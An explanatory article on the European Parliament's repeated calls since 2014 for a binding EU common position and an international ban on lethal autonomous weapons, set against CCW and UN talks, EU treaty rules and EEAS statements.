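# European Parliament calls for a common EU position on autonomous weapons

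## What a common EU position is and where it would apply

Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) are weapons that select and attack targets without further human action. Since 2014, governments have met at the United Nations in Geneva to discuss whether to ban or restrict them. During that time, the European Parliament, the EU's directly elected assembly, has asked the member states to agree on one position and defend it in those talks.

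The "common position" that the European Parliament is calling for is a specific legal act. Only the member states' governments, meeting in the Council of the EU, can adopt one, and they must then follow it. EU diplomats already speak in Geneva on behalf of all 27 members, but their statements there do not bind those governments.

### The weapons

A guided missile that flies to a target picked by a soldier is not a LAWS, however advanced its guidance. A drone that circles over an area and dives at whatever radar it detects comes much closer to being one, because nobody chose that particular radar. Diplomats call selecting a target and attacking it the "critical functions", and the dispute is over how far a machine may perform them on its own.

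For most of the talks, the states had no agreed description of the weapons under discussion. They adopted one on 4 September 2026. It covers any combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life as the result, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Shortly before the adoption, according to a United Nations transcript, the chair said that the test is what a system can do, regardless of what it was designed for. He also said that personnel who pick out a particular enemy formation have determined the targets themselves, but that a system still falls under the description if they give it only a category of objects and it chooses within that category.

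Aurel Sari, in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), describes networks in which one sensor spots a target, another node confirms it and a third fires, and these roles change during the battle. Read literally, the new wording could make a sensor part of a LAWS simply because it might feed data to one, even if the sensor is not itself a weapon. States might then have to give that sensor the legal review that the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires for new weapons. Sari finds it unclear whether anyone intended this.

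The role of people has been just as hard to settle. Many states and campaigners want rules that guarantee "meaningful human control", meaning that a person must keep real control over the decision to use force, but they disagree on what satisfies that standard. In *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a briefing to UN members, Robert in den Bosch, as chair of the Geneva talks, asked whether an operator who takes a device out of its box has thereby intervened. He answered "Probably not", but did not claim to know exactly what would count. His own draft used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and he expected an argument about that too.

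### Geneva and the consensus practice

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike indiscriminately. The convention provides a framework for five protocols, which contain the bans and restrictions. Each protocol covers a type of weapon or its effects, such as incendiary weapons, mines or explosives left behind by war. If the talks succeeded, the natural result would be a new protocol on autonomous weapons. In den Bosch counted 128 parties to the convention, including all the major military powers, which is unusual for a treaty of this kind.

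According to Bruun's *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, informal discussions began in 2014, and a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has led them since 2017. The word "experts" is a little misleading, because the group is open to every CCW party and its speakers are mostly diplomats with instructions from their capitals. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists only ten meeting days for the group in all of 2026.

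In 2023 the CCW parties told the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Governments disagree about that nature. Some want a legally binding instrument, meaning a treaty or a new CCW protocol, while others would accept a political declaration or guidelines at most. The mandate let the group work out what rules might contain while leaving open whether they would be binding. Its drafts took a two-tier approach, prohibiting some autonomous weapons outright and regulating the rest. The regulations under discussion included self-destruct mechanisms, limits on where and for how long a system may operate, and a cap on the number of attacks it may carry out by itself.

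The group adopted its final report by consensus. In CCW practice, consensus requires only that no party objects, so a state can let a text through while opposing nearly everything that others hope to build on it. Türkiye, for example, said it was ready to join the consensus on the understanding that the text created no new obligations. In the same speech, it repeated its view that the group's work should never become a step towards a binding instrument.

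A single objection can also stop the text, because the parties do not vote and so cannot outvote the objector. Human Rights Watch's *Countering Consensus through Humanitarian Disarmament* (2021) describes how a few countries used such objections at that year's review conference to prevent progress on autonomous weapons and incendiary weapons. The objection need not concern weapons. In November 2024, Russia refused to confirm the rules of procedure unless the meeting restricted the participation of observers, and the parties ended up holding their annual meeting informally, according to Varella's *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (2024).

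The CCW does not clearly require its parties to decide by consensus. Disarmament Insight (2011), a blog on disarmament diplomacy, noted that the article on amendments and new protocols never uses the word "consensus", and that the conference rules provide for votes in a number of situations. But the parties have never held a vote. A United Nations document for the second review conference records the understanding that they proceed by consensus and that "no decisions have been taken by vote". A majority might find a legal way to hold a vote, but this would break with decades of practice and risk driving out the military powers whose presence is the CCW's main attraction.

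### New York and the majority vote

The UN General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, does not need consensus to adopt a resolution. It works under the Assembly's rules, which allow voting, as UNODA (2026) explains in a paper on the UN's disarmament bodies. All UN members sit on the committee, including the dozens that never joined the CCW. A state that opposes a resolution can vote against it but cannot block it alone.

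In resolution 78/241, the UN General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views on autonomous weapons. The resulting report of July 2024, which WFUNA's *WIMUN New York 2026 Study Guide* (2025) reprints for student debaters, set out states' definitions, concerns and ideas for next steps. Resolution 79/62 then led to informal consultations in New York, which were the occasion for in den Bosch's briefing. By 29 October 2026, 163 countries had voted for that year's resolution in the First Committee, according to Løvold (2026) in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*.

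A resolution of this sort is not binding, but the Assembly can start negotiations or adopt a treaty text that a consensus forum has failed to adopt. It adopted the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013 after three states had blocked the text at the negotiating conference. However, a treaty binds only the states that join it, and the states that would have blocked it in Geneva can stay out. In den Bosch preferred taking extra time in the CCW to getting a quick result with little support among the important military states. *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026) quotes Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, who takes the opposite view. She argues that consensus in the CCW has turned from an aspiration into "a requirement without which action is impossible", and that this gives leverage to whoever is willing to withhold agreement.

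All 27 EU member states are parties to the CCW, but the EU itself has attended since 1995 as an observer, and in November 2026 Russia used that status to contest when the EU may speak. The EU may also speak in the General Assembly but has no vote there. An EU position therefore has influence in Geneva or New York only if the 27 national delegations act on it, and EU law determines whether they are required to do so.

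### What the treaty requires

The term "common position" comes from the Maastricht Treaty of 1992, which created the EU's common foreign and security policy. The Lisbon Treaty, in force since 2009, dropped the term, but people in Brussels and Strasbourg still use it. A common position now takes the form of a Council decision under Article 29 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union*. The decision defines the Union's approach to a particular geographical or thematic matter, and member states "shall ensure that their national policies conform to the Union positions".

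Article 34 of the Treaty on European Union requires member states to coordinate at international conferences and to "uphold the Union's positions in such forums". The High Representative, who is the EU's foreign policy chief and a Vice-President of the Commission, organises this coordination. In practice, the European External Action Service (EEAS), the diplomatic service under the High Representative, does much of the work.

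The hard part is Article 31, under which the Council decides unanimously. A government that dislikes a proposed position on autonomous weapons has a few ways to respond:

- It can vote against, and the proposal fails.
- It can simply abstain. The decision passes and binds it like everyone else.
- It can abstain and add a formal declaration. The decision then commits the Union, and the abstaining state need not apply it, but has to refrain from anything likely to impede it. If at least a third of the member states (nine of the 27) do this, and they hold at least a third of the EU's population, the decision falls.

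Article 31 also allows decisions by qualified majority in some cases, for instance when the heads of government have already set the strategic line, which itself requires unanimity. None of these exceptions applies to decisions with military or defence implications, and a government with an arms programme to protect would almost certainly argue that a decision on autonomous weapons has them. A single member state can therefore block a common position in the Council, just as a single state can block agreement in Geneva, where the position is meant to help break a deadlock.

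The Parliament has no vote on a common position. Article 36 requires the High Representative to consult it regularly on the main choices in foreign policy and to ensure that its views are "duly taken into consideration". The Parliament may put questions and make recommendations to the Council and the High Representative, but it cannot adopt or veto a common position. It also cannot formally propose one, a right that Article 30 gives to member states and the High Representative. Its 2018 resolution on autonomous weapons could therefore only urge governments to adopt a common position.

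Article 24 of the Treaty on European Union keeps the EU's Court of Justice out of most foreign policy, so a member state that ignored a common position would anger other members but probably wouldn't be taken to court.

### Four kinds of agreement

Diplomats and journalists use "the EU position" to mean several different things. One member state might want a binding treaty on autonomous weapons while another wants only a political declaration.

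A Council decision under Article 29 would have to deal with that disagreement. If the decision committed the Union to seek a treaty, the government that preferred a declaration would have to support the treaty in Geneva and New York or, if it had formally abstained, at least not work against it. The ministers could avoid the question by using vague wording, but they would then be bound only to a vague commitment.

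Council conclusions are a political text that ministers agree on at a meeting. They can be influential, since officials quote them for years and governments do not like to contradict their own words. But they are not decisions under Article 29, so they do not create its duty to conform. Both governments in the example could agree to conclusions that called for "effective international rules" and still have different ideas of what they had promised.

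An EU representative reads out an EU statement in a meeting after all the member states have approved the text. Any member state can have a sentence removed, so the statement covers only what they already agree on. Afterwards, one government can still propose a treaty and another a declaration. Article 24 of the Treaty on European Union imposes a general duty of loyalty to the Union's foreign policy, which a lawyer might use to argue against such separate proposals, but a national proposal on a point the statement left open hardly contradicts the statement.

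EU member states can vote the same way without having agreed on a common position. If all 27 support the same General Assembly resolution, they may have different reasons, and their votes don't oblige them to vote the same way next year. A split vote is more informative, because it shows that either no binding position covered the resolution or a member state broke it.

### A precedent from biological weapons

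The Council of the European Union has adopted formal positions for disarmament conferences before. On 18 July 2011, about five months before the seventh review conference of the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention, it adopted *Council Decision 2011/429/CFSP* (2011), based on Article 29. The convention bans biological weapons but has no system for verifying that states comply.

The decision has ten articles. It opens with the objective of reviewing how the convention works and exploring ways to strengthen it, and its priorities are confidence in compliance, national implementation and wider membership. The EU was to back a five-year extension for the convention's small support unit and an action plan to bring in more states. It was also to press for simpler forms for states' annual declarations and explore ways to give meetings between review conferences more decision-making power, possibly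 by making their final reports binding. Under Article 9, the EU carries out this position, already set in law, through concrete proposals to the conference, démarches (formal diplomatic approaches to other governments) and statements by the High Representative or the EU delegation.

The ministers were much more careful on verification, the most contested subject. They called it a central element of a complete disarmament regime, acknowledged that there was no consensus on it, and committed the Union only to look for "options that could achieve similar goals". A binding position can therefore be precise about declaration forms while staying vague on the central dispute. A position on autonomous weapons could likewise be firm on legal reviews and exchanges of information and evasive on whether the EU wants a treaty. To be of much use in Geneva, it would have to settle that question and specify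 which weapons the EU wants to prohibit and how much human control it demands for the rest. It might also need to set out what the members should do in New York if the CCW stays blocked.

A common position might also need renewing. The Council of the European Union adopted one for the 2006 biological weapons conference, replaced it with a decision in 2011, and cited both when it wrote the next one in 2015.

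## What the Parliament has asked for since 2014

The Parliament first called for a ban on autonomous weapons on 27 February 2014, a few months before governments began discussing them in Geneva. The call was one line in a resolution on armed drones. Remote pilots chose those drones' targets, and members were mainly worried about strikes that killed people outside any declared war.

*Joint motion for a resolution on the use of armed drones* (Salafranca Sánchez-Neyra, Danjean and colleagues, 2014) called on the High Representative, the member states and the Council to ban the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons, meaning weapons that allow strikes "without human intervention". Five political groups wrote it together, including the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), the Parliament's largest group. The motion also urged the Council to adopt a common position, but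 only on the use of armed drones. Such a position could have dealt with targeted killings without covering machines that choose their own targets.

The European Parliament's summary of the adopted resolution lists the same ban and the same addressees. The Dutch peace organisation PAX reports in *European Parliament resolution on killer robots a first* that the vote was 534 to 49. Even the EPP's draft, which the Parliament published as *Motion for a resolution* (2014), held that a drone's autonomous decision to use lethal force should be illegal.

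Over the next four years, members repeated the call for a ban in texts on broader subjects. *Resolutie van het Europees Parlement over autonome wapensystemen* (Bütikofer, Valero and colleagues, 2018), the Greens' draft for a later resolution, lists a recommendation of July 2016 on the UN General Assembly, a human rights resolution of December 2017 and a negotiating position of March 2018 on EU money for the arms industry.

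In July 2018 the Parliament sent the Council another recommendation on the General Assembly. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Parliamentary actions in Europe* reports that this time it asked for a common position on autonomous weapons as well as a ban, and gives the vote as 390 to 103 with 110 abstentions. Support was much weaker than in 2014, but such recommendations cover the whole UN agenda, so members could have abstained for reasons unrelated to autonomous weapons.

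### The resolution of September 2018

The Greens began the next attempt, as Greens/EFA's *European Parliament to call for a ban on killer robots* (2018) recounts, and this time the whole resolution was about autonomous weapons. Their draft already called for the international ban and made the annual meeting of the CCW parties in November 2018 the deadline for the common position. Governments would decide at that meeting on the mandate for the following year's talks, as the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Heed the European Parliament's Call* (2018) explains.

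The joint text kept both. Members adopted it on 12 September by 566 votes to 47, with 73 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Resolution on autonomous weapon systems* (2018). The governments then had about ten weeks to agree on a position, which required unanimity.

Members asked for a common position that would ensure meaningful human control over the critical functions of weapons, "including during deployment" (quoted in Conn, 2018, *European Parliament Passes Resolution Supporting a Ban on Killer Robots*). They separately asked the EU to work towards negotiations on a legally binding instrument prohibiting LAWS. They did not require the common position to include the treaty, so a Council decision that required only human control would have met the first request in full.

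Accounts also differ on who was supposed to act. Conn names the member states and the European Council, the summit of national leaders, and the Greens' draft also addressed the request for a common position to the summit. But ministers in the Council would have to adopt the legal act. The Parliament's press release, reprinted in the Aotearoa New Zealand Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Killer robot ban* (2018), names the High Representative, the member states and the Council, which is presumably what members of the Parliament meant.

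In the same resolution, members wrote that the Parliament "has repeatedly called" for a common position, a ban and negotiations. *The European Defence Fund* (2024), a paper by Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons, quotes the passage as evidence that the Parliament has been the most explicit of the EU institutions. The Parliament had certainly called repeatedly for a ban, but it is less clear that it had done so for a common position, since the one members requested in 2014 concerned armed drones.

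### What the EPP wanted instead

The EPP backed the joint text, but a week before the vote it had tabled a very different motion. Gahler, Preda and colleagues (2018), in *Motion for a resolution on autonomous weapon systems*, cited the same four earlier texts as the Greens but left out the Greens' description of them as urging a ban on autonomous weapons. Three of the motion's signatories, Michael Gahler, Tunne Kelam and José Ignacio Salafranca Sánchez-Neyra, had signed the joint motion for a ban in 2014.

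| | EPP motion | Joint text |
|---|---|---|
| What makes a weapon autonomous | Its makers designed it to change its own logic, disregard its task and alter its rules of engagement | It lacks meaningful human control over selecting and attacking individual targets |
| What human control requires | The operator can change the weapon's task or stop an attack | Control over the critical functions, including during deployment |
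| Common position | Yes, with no date | Yes, before the CCW meeting of November 2018 |
| International ban | No | Yes, through a binding instrument |
| Warning about losing a technological edge | Yes | No |

The EPP's definition sets three conditions, all of which a weapon must meet to count as autonomous. The drone that dives at whatever radar it detects would not have qualified, because it never rewrites its own logic or abandons its task. It is hard to think of a weapon that would qualify, since an army has little use for one designed to disregard its orders. Governments could therefore have accepted strict limits on LAWS under this definition without giving up anything they were likely to build.

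The standard for human control was similarly lenient. Control would count as "meaningful" even if a machine found, chose and attacked a person, as long as an operator could call off the attack. Gahler and colleagues did not specify how much time the operator should have to do so. The Greens' draft required people to control the selection of targets.

The motion did contain some real restrictions. It exempted weapons that defend against missiles, munitions and aircraft, but called for human operators to make every decision to attack an aircraft with people in it. Gahler and colleagues also made the sensible point that, because the CCW parties disagreed so much, an EU working definition of LAWS and of meaningful human control could shape international standards.

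The joint text only partly solved that problem. It defined LAWS by the absence of meaningful human control, so the definition was no clearer than that phrase. In the plenary debate the day before the vote, Neena Gill, a British Labour member, asked how the Commission and the EEAS defined the phrase, and what type and degree of control they had in mind. The High Representative, Federica Mogherini, replied that even the definition of the weapons was not yet fully clear.

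The joint text kept some of the EPP's wording. The European Student Think Tank's *Towards Comprehensive Regulation* (2025) quotes a clause excluding "automated, remotely operated and teleoperated systems", words that also appear in the EPP motion. Members also stated that EU forces operated no LAWS at the time. Yet they described LAWS as ranging from "missiles capable of selective targeting" to machines that learn whom to fight, and a government could struggle to show that none of its existing missiles fit the lower end of that range.

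In the debate, Eugen Freund, an Austrian Social Democrat, tried to explain the difference between automated and autonomous weapons. He said that systems already on the market could track and destroy incoming missiles without human intervention, but that people had programmed them. In the next step, algorithms would decide whether a drone destroyed the target it had recognised. People write those algorithms too, so the distinction is less clear than Freund made it sound.

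### The argument about rivals

The EPP's main objection to strict limits was that Europe's rivals might not accept them. Gahler and colleagues warned that too many "self-imposed restrictions" could make Europe lose its technological edge and possible battlefield advantages if other major powers did not intend to follow similar rules. This warning is about Europe restraining itself alone, and it has little force against a treaty that the other powers join and obey.

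Anna Fotyga, speaking for the conservative ECR group, took the argument further. Experts had told the Parliament's defence subcommittee that no Western democracy had a fully autonomous lethal weapon, she said, according to the European Parliament's *Verbatim report of proceedings* (2018). The threat came mainly from authoritarian regimes, which do not readily submit to international law, and a ban could therefore become a tool of manipulation. This is a stronger objection than the one in the EPP motion, because it also applies to a treaty that everyone signs. (It is not clear whether Fotyga's group sponsored the joint text. The Parliament's English summary leaves it off the list, while the French version, European Parliament's *Résolution sur les systèmes d'armes autonomes* (2018), includes it.)

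Other members shared the concern about rivals. Psaledakis (2018), who covered the debate for Euronews, cited a Russian news report that the arms maker Kalashnikov had developed a weapon that could identify targets and make decisions. Some members also feared that legislation could slow research on artificial intelligence for everyday use.

Bogdan Zdrojewski, who opened for the EPP, said that no rule should block work on autonomous weapons, because that would harm Europe's security. He wanted human control and clear legal responsibility for the use of these weapons. He also said that a good definition was necessary and that "we have it". Gahler sounded more worried, calling killer robots frightening and saying that weapons must not be allowed to act independently and endanger humanity. He did not mention a ban and asked only for a common position, which he thought would bring legal certainty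 and a shared political course.

Reinhard Bütikofer of the Greens replied most directly to the worry about rivals. He said that if such weapons existed, states probably could not keep them to themselves. A European lead would then be worth less than the EPP supposed, since other groups would soon have the weapons too. However, a treaty binds states, not armed groups that can build or buy drones. Bütikofer's point shows why Europe might want to stop these weapons from being developed at all, but it doesn't show that a ban would do so.

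Arne Lietz, a German Social Democrat, argued that the international ban on chemical weapons should be both a warning and an encouragement, and that governments should act before companies produced and exported autonomous weapons. He did not explain how anyone would verify a ban on autonomous weapons. Inspectors can look for a banned chemical, but a prohibited drone may differ from a permitted one by only a few lines of software.

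Fabio Massimo Castaldo, for the Eurosceptic EFDD group, doubted that the military benefits would outweigh the dangers. He said that it would be difficult to find out who was responsible for a crime, and that the weapons could spread, make mistakes or be hacked. He wanted negotiations on an instrument that would prohibit their use or restrict it almost completely. Sabine Lösing of the Left expected a new arms race and a lower threshold for military intervention.

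Lösing also accused the Parliament's negotiator of ignoring the majority. In March 2018 members had voted to exclude autonomous weapons from the EU's industrial development programme for defence, and she complained that the deal with the Council and the Commission had dropped the exclusion. In its September resolution, the Parliament recalled that vote and announced that it would take a similar approach to the future European Defence Fund.

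Ana Gomes, for the Social Democrats, wanted a binding common position that clearly prohibited developing these weapons, so that the High Representative's staff could speak for the whole Union in November. She named Britain and France as reluctant, and linked this to their experimental combat drones, Taranis and nEUROn. Either government could veto the position. She said the drones should come under political control at the European level.

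### Exports and the vote of 2021

On 14 November 2018, days before the CCW meeting, members adopted a resolution on arms exports by 427 votes to 150, with 97 abstentions (European Parliament, *Council's annual report in accordance with the operative provision 8*, 2018). They repeated a call to ban exports of products used to develop and produce autonomous lethal weapons. The EU has had a legally binding common position on arms exports since 2008, with eight criteria for granting licences, but member states interpret the criteria differently. This suggests that even a binding position on autonomous weapons might not produce one policy.

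The Parliament returned to the subject in January 2021 with a resolution on military uses of artificial intelligence. The French member Gilles Lebreton wrote the resolution, which passed by 364 votes to 274, with 52 abstentions. About 53% of the members who took part voted in favour, compared with 82% in September 2018. *New European Parliament report calls for hemming in use of military AI*, an article from the defence publisher Janes, nevertheless calls the 2021 majority "overwhelming".

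Members still insisted on an EU strategy to prohibit LAWS, and Lebreton said that artificial intelligence must remain a tool for assisting decisions. They wanted an international ban on weapons that Tigner's *No 'human-out-of-the-loop' for autonomous weapons, says new European Parliament report* describes as having a "human out of the loop". In military jargon, a human "in the loop" takes part in the decision to attack, a human "on the loop" watches and can step in, and a human "out of the loop" has no part in the decision. The EPP had accepted roughly the second arrangement as meaningful control in 2018.

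Members also asked the EU to lead efforts towards a global framework for military artificial intelligence. The report covered far more than LAWS, so the closer vote does not prove that members' support for a ban had fallen.

### Drones in 2026

By January 2026 the Parliament's attention had shifted to drone warfare. Russian drones had entered the airspace of several member states, and MEPs wrote that drones had caused more casualties in Ukraine than any other weapon. The resolution they adopted on 22 January, *Drones and new systems of warfare* (2026), is mostly about how to make, buy and use more drones. The official summary, which has the same title, gives the vote as 483 to 68 with 76 abstentions and does not mention human control.

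In paragraph 180 of the resolution itself, the Parliament called on the member states to ensure that international law and "a human-in-the-loop principle" strictly govern new weapons, including drones with autonomous capabilities, so that people keep meaningful control over lethal force. Taken literally, this is stricter than the EPP's 2018 standard, because an operator who can only stop an attack is not in the loop. But paragraph 180 is the only paragraph under the heading on governance, ethics and international law, and it contains neither a ban nor a common position.

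A few paragraphs earlier, in paragraph 177, members had asked for more autonomy in drones. They cited Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's drone attack on Russian air bases in June 2025, and the technology that enabled the drones to "autonomously identify and engage military targets" as a reason to promote artificial intelligence in the European drone industry. They also encouraged the European Defence Fund to support research, testing and deployment of AI for autonomous drone operation and navigation. Autonomous navigation alone need not concern supporters of a ban, but a drone that identifies and engages targets autonomously performs the critical functions that the Parliament wanted to keep under human control in 2018.

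In paragraph 57, members recommended that national armies add "drone strike teams with autonomous decision cycles" to their brigades. In the paragraph before it, they praised Ukraine's decentralised drone units, which platoons control themselves. The "autonomous" teams may therefore be soldiers who can decide to strike without waiting for permission from headquarters, in which case people would still make every decision.

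Electronic warfare explains much of the tension between these requests. When an enemy jams the radio link, the operator can no longer receive images from the drone or send it commands. The drone is then useless if it must wait for approval, but can carry on if it can choose a target itself. Members wanted drones that could cope with jamming. They supported connecting drones to their operators by fibre-optic cable, which keeps a person involved, but they also asked for investment in swarm autonomy and for training in "autonomous targeting". They did not explain how an operator could approve each attack by a swarm that has lost contact.

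In paragraph 179, members warned that fully autonomous drones would make planning much harder for armies and civil emergency services, and could lead to autonomous swarms, strikes deep inside a country and targeted assassinations. They discussed what would happen "once deployed", although in 2018 they had wanted to prevent anyone from producing such weapons.

Members also returned to the concern about a technological edge, which the joint text of 2018 had left out. They wanted to bring artificial intelligence and swarm autonomy into Europe's defence industry quickly to "preserve the Union's technological edge". The preamble cites six earlier resolutions of the Parliament, on Ukraine, airspace violations and defence policy, but not the 2018 resolution on autonomous weapons. It does, however, refer to the UN disarmament office's recommendations on LAWS.

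In paragraph 91, the Parliament asked for binding rules of another kind, calling on the Commission to create an EU framework for military drone operations that covers rules of engagement, certification, the use of airspace and ethical safeguards. The framework would govern how European forces use drones, but it would not commit member states to supporting a treaty in Geneva. Paragraph 180 would not do so either, because each government could follow it at home while opposing a ban abroad.

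## How the Council and the EU's diplomats have answered

Federica Mogherini, then the High Representative, responded to the Parliament's September 2018 resolution in the plenary debate on 11 September, before members voted on it. She told them that the subject might look like science fiction but was not, Psaledakis reported. Only she and the member states could formally propose a common position to the Council.

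The EEAS's summary of Mogherini's speech, *Autonomous weapons must remain under human control, Mogherini says at European Parliament* (2018), credits the EU with a "clear and strong position" on four points: international law applies to all weapons; humans must make the decisions on lethal force, control the weapons they use and remain accountable; the CCW is the appropriate framework; and policy should not hamper civilian research, including on artificial intelligence.

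The four points include neither a ban nor a plan for a common position. The EEAS added that the resolution reflected the EU's position, which is true of human control and international law but leaves out members' main demand. The EEAS came close to that demand in one sentence, which called for regulation that "defines the prohibited aspects of such technology", but such rules could still permit most autonomous weapons.

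Mogherini planned to raise the matter with the EU's defence ministers and to keep consulting the Global Tech Panel, a group of technology experts she had first convened that June. Ministers could have started work on a Council decision, but only ten weeks remained before the Parliament's deadline.

### Three statements in Geneva

EU diplomats spoke about autonomous weapons in Geneva before and after the vote, so their wording can be compared. The three EEAS texts, all from 2018, are *Group of Governmental Experts Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (12 April), *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (27 August) and *EU Statement* (22 November).

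| | April | August | November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions on lethal force | Humans "should" make them | No sentence on this | Humans "must" make them |
| Human control | "Sufficient" control over the weapons | Humans must remain in control of development, deployment and use | "Appropriate" control throughout a weapon's life cycle |
| International humanitarian law | Applies fully; legal reviews of new weapons are "crucial" | Weapons technology must comply with it | Applies fully; legal reviews remain "a relevant tool" |
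| The right forum | The CCW | The CCW | The CCW |
| New rules | Discuss options for regulation, with the outcome open | No sentence on this | Consider regulatory options and keep all of them open |

The August statement covered only one agenda item, on military uses of the technology, so the lack of any mention of new rules means little. It is more useful to compare April with November.

The clearest change in wording is from "should" to "must". The Parliament's vote may not have caused it, since the EEAS attributes "must" to a speech Mogherini gave the day before. The EEAS wrote its summary after the vote, however, so this is not conclusive. The GGE's guiding principles are another possible cause. The experts had agreed on them in August, and the EU built much of its November statement around them without mentioning the Parliament.

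The wording on legal reviews weakened from "crucial" to "a relevant tool". In April, EU diplomats wanted a preliminary working definition of LAWS, but in November they acknowledged how hard it was to agree on one. They said that technical attributes alone would not be enough, because the technology changes too quickly, and wanted to examine what level and kind of human control a weapon needs at each stage of its life.

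The Parliament probably also took some wording from the EU's diplomats. The EEAS text from April excludes "automated, remotely operated, and teleoperated systems" from LAWS, and the Parliament's resolution uses almost the same words five months later.

The EU's position on a treaty barely changed. In April its diplomats wanted the GGE to discuss regulating weapons that might not meet the requirements of international law, "without prejudice to its outcome", and noted that member states had submitted proposals. In November they supported another year of talks, possibly leading to an outcome document, and suggested developing the guiding principles to set out the elements of human control. They said the best way forward was to concentrate on substance "without closing off any particular future option".

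This sentence left a treaty, a declaration and no new instrument equally possible. The EU read it out on the second day of the meeting that the Parliament had set as its deadline. The EU's statement does not mention a common position.

### What had changed by 2025

In a 2023 progress report on weapons of mass destruction, the EU went back from the firmer wording to "should", writing that "human responsibility for decisions over the use of weapons should be maintained". In the same passage, it still wrote that human accountability "must" be preserved. Kulueva and Bidas quote the report in their policy brief for the European Student Think Tank.

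A bigger change appears in the European Union's *General exchange of views* (2025), a working paper of 24 November in which only one of the ten paragraphs is mainly about autonomous weapons. The rest cover subjects such as mines, incendiary weapons, Gaza and the war in Ukraine. The paper sets out the views of the EU, Norway, Ukraine and six other countries. The CCW parties had planned a three-day annual meeting that month but cut it to one day of administrative and procedural decisions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW meets under shortened format* (2025).

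In that paragraph the EU "recalls its support for the two-tier approach", which implies that it had backed the approach before. The approach includes outright prohibitions, a substantive change from the EU's statements of April and November 2018, which mentioned only options for regulation. But the EU did not specify which weapons it would prohibit, or whether the prohibition should be legally binding. Governments could write both tiers into a treaty or into a political declaration that they promise to follow.

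The EU also wrote that people must retain "context-appropriate human judgment and control" over LAWS, a phrase taken nearly word for word from the GGE chair's draft. Using it was a sensible way to support the chair, but the phrase was a compromise that others would continue to negotiate, and the EU did not explain what it thought the phrase required.

The Parliament's preferred phrase, "meaningful human control", appears neither in this paper nor in the three statements of 2018. The difference matters because the Parliament defined LAWS as weapons that lack meaningful human control. Under that definition, demanding control over LAWS makes little sense, because a weapon under such control would not count as LAWS. Under the EU's wording, LAWS are a wider class, and states could keep some of them if they controlled them properly.

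The EU's choice of forum had not changed. It called the CCW "the relevant international forum" and expected "concrete results by the end of 2026". It took a similar position at the UN Disarmament Commission in New York, where all UN members discuss recommendations on disarmament. The EEAS's *EU Statement* to a working group there supports recommendations on human control and accountability, but asks the group not to duplicate existing discussions, including those of the GGE.

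The European Union defended this preference by stressing that the major military powers had to stay engaged and that the convention had already produced a protocol on incendiary weapons and another banning blinding lasers. But its paper contains no plan for what to do if the CCW fails. In November 2026 the review conference extended the talks for two more years without a firm commitment to binding rules, according to the Associated Press' *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

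### Do the statements amount to a common position?

There is a reasonable case that the EU's agreed statements amount to a common position. Every member state approved them, and their main points have stayed the same since 2018. A lawyer could argue that they are among "the Union's positions", which governments have to uphold under Article 34. The November 2018 text is also fairly close in substance to the common position the Parliament wanted, since MEPs had asked for that position to require human control and had called for a treaty separately.

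The EU's position is less close to the Parliament's than it looks. The Parliament wanted human control over the critical functions, while the EU said that humans must make "the decisions with regard to the use of lethal force". Suppose a commander launches a drone that circles over an area and picks a radar to destroy. The commander has decided to use lethal force, but the drone has selected the target. Governments could disagree about whether this meets the EU's requirement.

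To contradict these statements, a government would have to deny that humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, or argue that machines should decide on lethal force without people. Few governments would want to defend either view in public. Separate national proposals for a treaty or a declaration do not contradict the statements. The EEAS text of April 2018 treated the members' own proposals as a contribution to the talks and did not suggest that they breached an agreed line.

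The Council also does not appear to have adopted a decision on autonomous weapons under Article 29, the legal form a common position would take. EU diplomats cite no such decision in any of these texts, though this is weak evidence because diplomatic statements often leave out their legal basis. But the Parliament asked for a common position in September 2018, after the EU's April and August statements, so members clearly did not think those statements were one.

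The EU as such endorsed neither a legally binding instrument nor a general ban on LAWS in the three statements of 2018 or the paper of 2025. Kulueva and Bidas, however, write that the EU "unequivocally endorses" the UN Secretary-General's call for a legal document prohibiting LAWS. Their evidence comes largely from resolutions of the Parliament, and they treat the Parliament's definition of LAWS as the EU's. The mistake is easy to make because the Parliament is an EU institution and its resolutions appear in the EU's legal database, but a resolution is a request to the governments and does not show that they agreed.

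The statements amount to an agreement on principles. They allow EU diplomats to speak on behalf of 27 countries and would be useful in drafting a Council decision, but they leave open the questions that such a decision would have to answer to have much effect in Geneva.

### The rule on defence money

The Parliament has much more power over EU spending. The European Defence Fund pays for joint research and development of military equipment, and the Parliament and the Council had to agree on Regulation 2021/697, which created it. The Council needed only a qualified majority, so no single government could veto the regulation. MEPs had failed to get autonomous weapons excluded from the earlier defence programme, but they got the exclusion into Article 10 of this regulation.

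Under that article, the Fund may not support the development of lethal autonomous weapons that allow no meaningful human control over selecting and engaging targets in strikes against people. It may still pay for early warning systems and defensive countermeasures.

The exclusion is narrower than it first sounds:

- A weapon is eligible if it makes human control possible. An army might later use the same weapon in a mode without that control.
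- The rule concerns strikes against people. A drone that attacks radars could therefore qualify, although a radar may well have a crew beside it.
- The exception for countermeasures leaves room for systems that shoot down incoming drones or missiles without waiting for an operator.
- The regulation does not define meaningful human control, so the Commission has to judge borderline projects when it screens applications.

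The rule also applies only to money from the Fund. A government can develop an excluded weapon with its national budget and then deploy it. Kulueva and Bidas found similar exclusions in two EU defence texts from 2023, and a bar on acquiring such weapons in a Commission document from 2024. They infer that the EU refuses to deploy LAWS, but national armies deploy weapons, and funding conditions do not restrict which ones they use.

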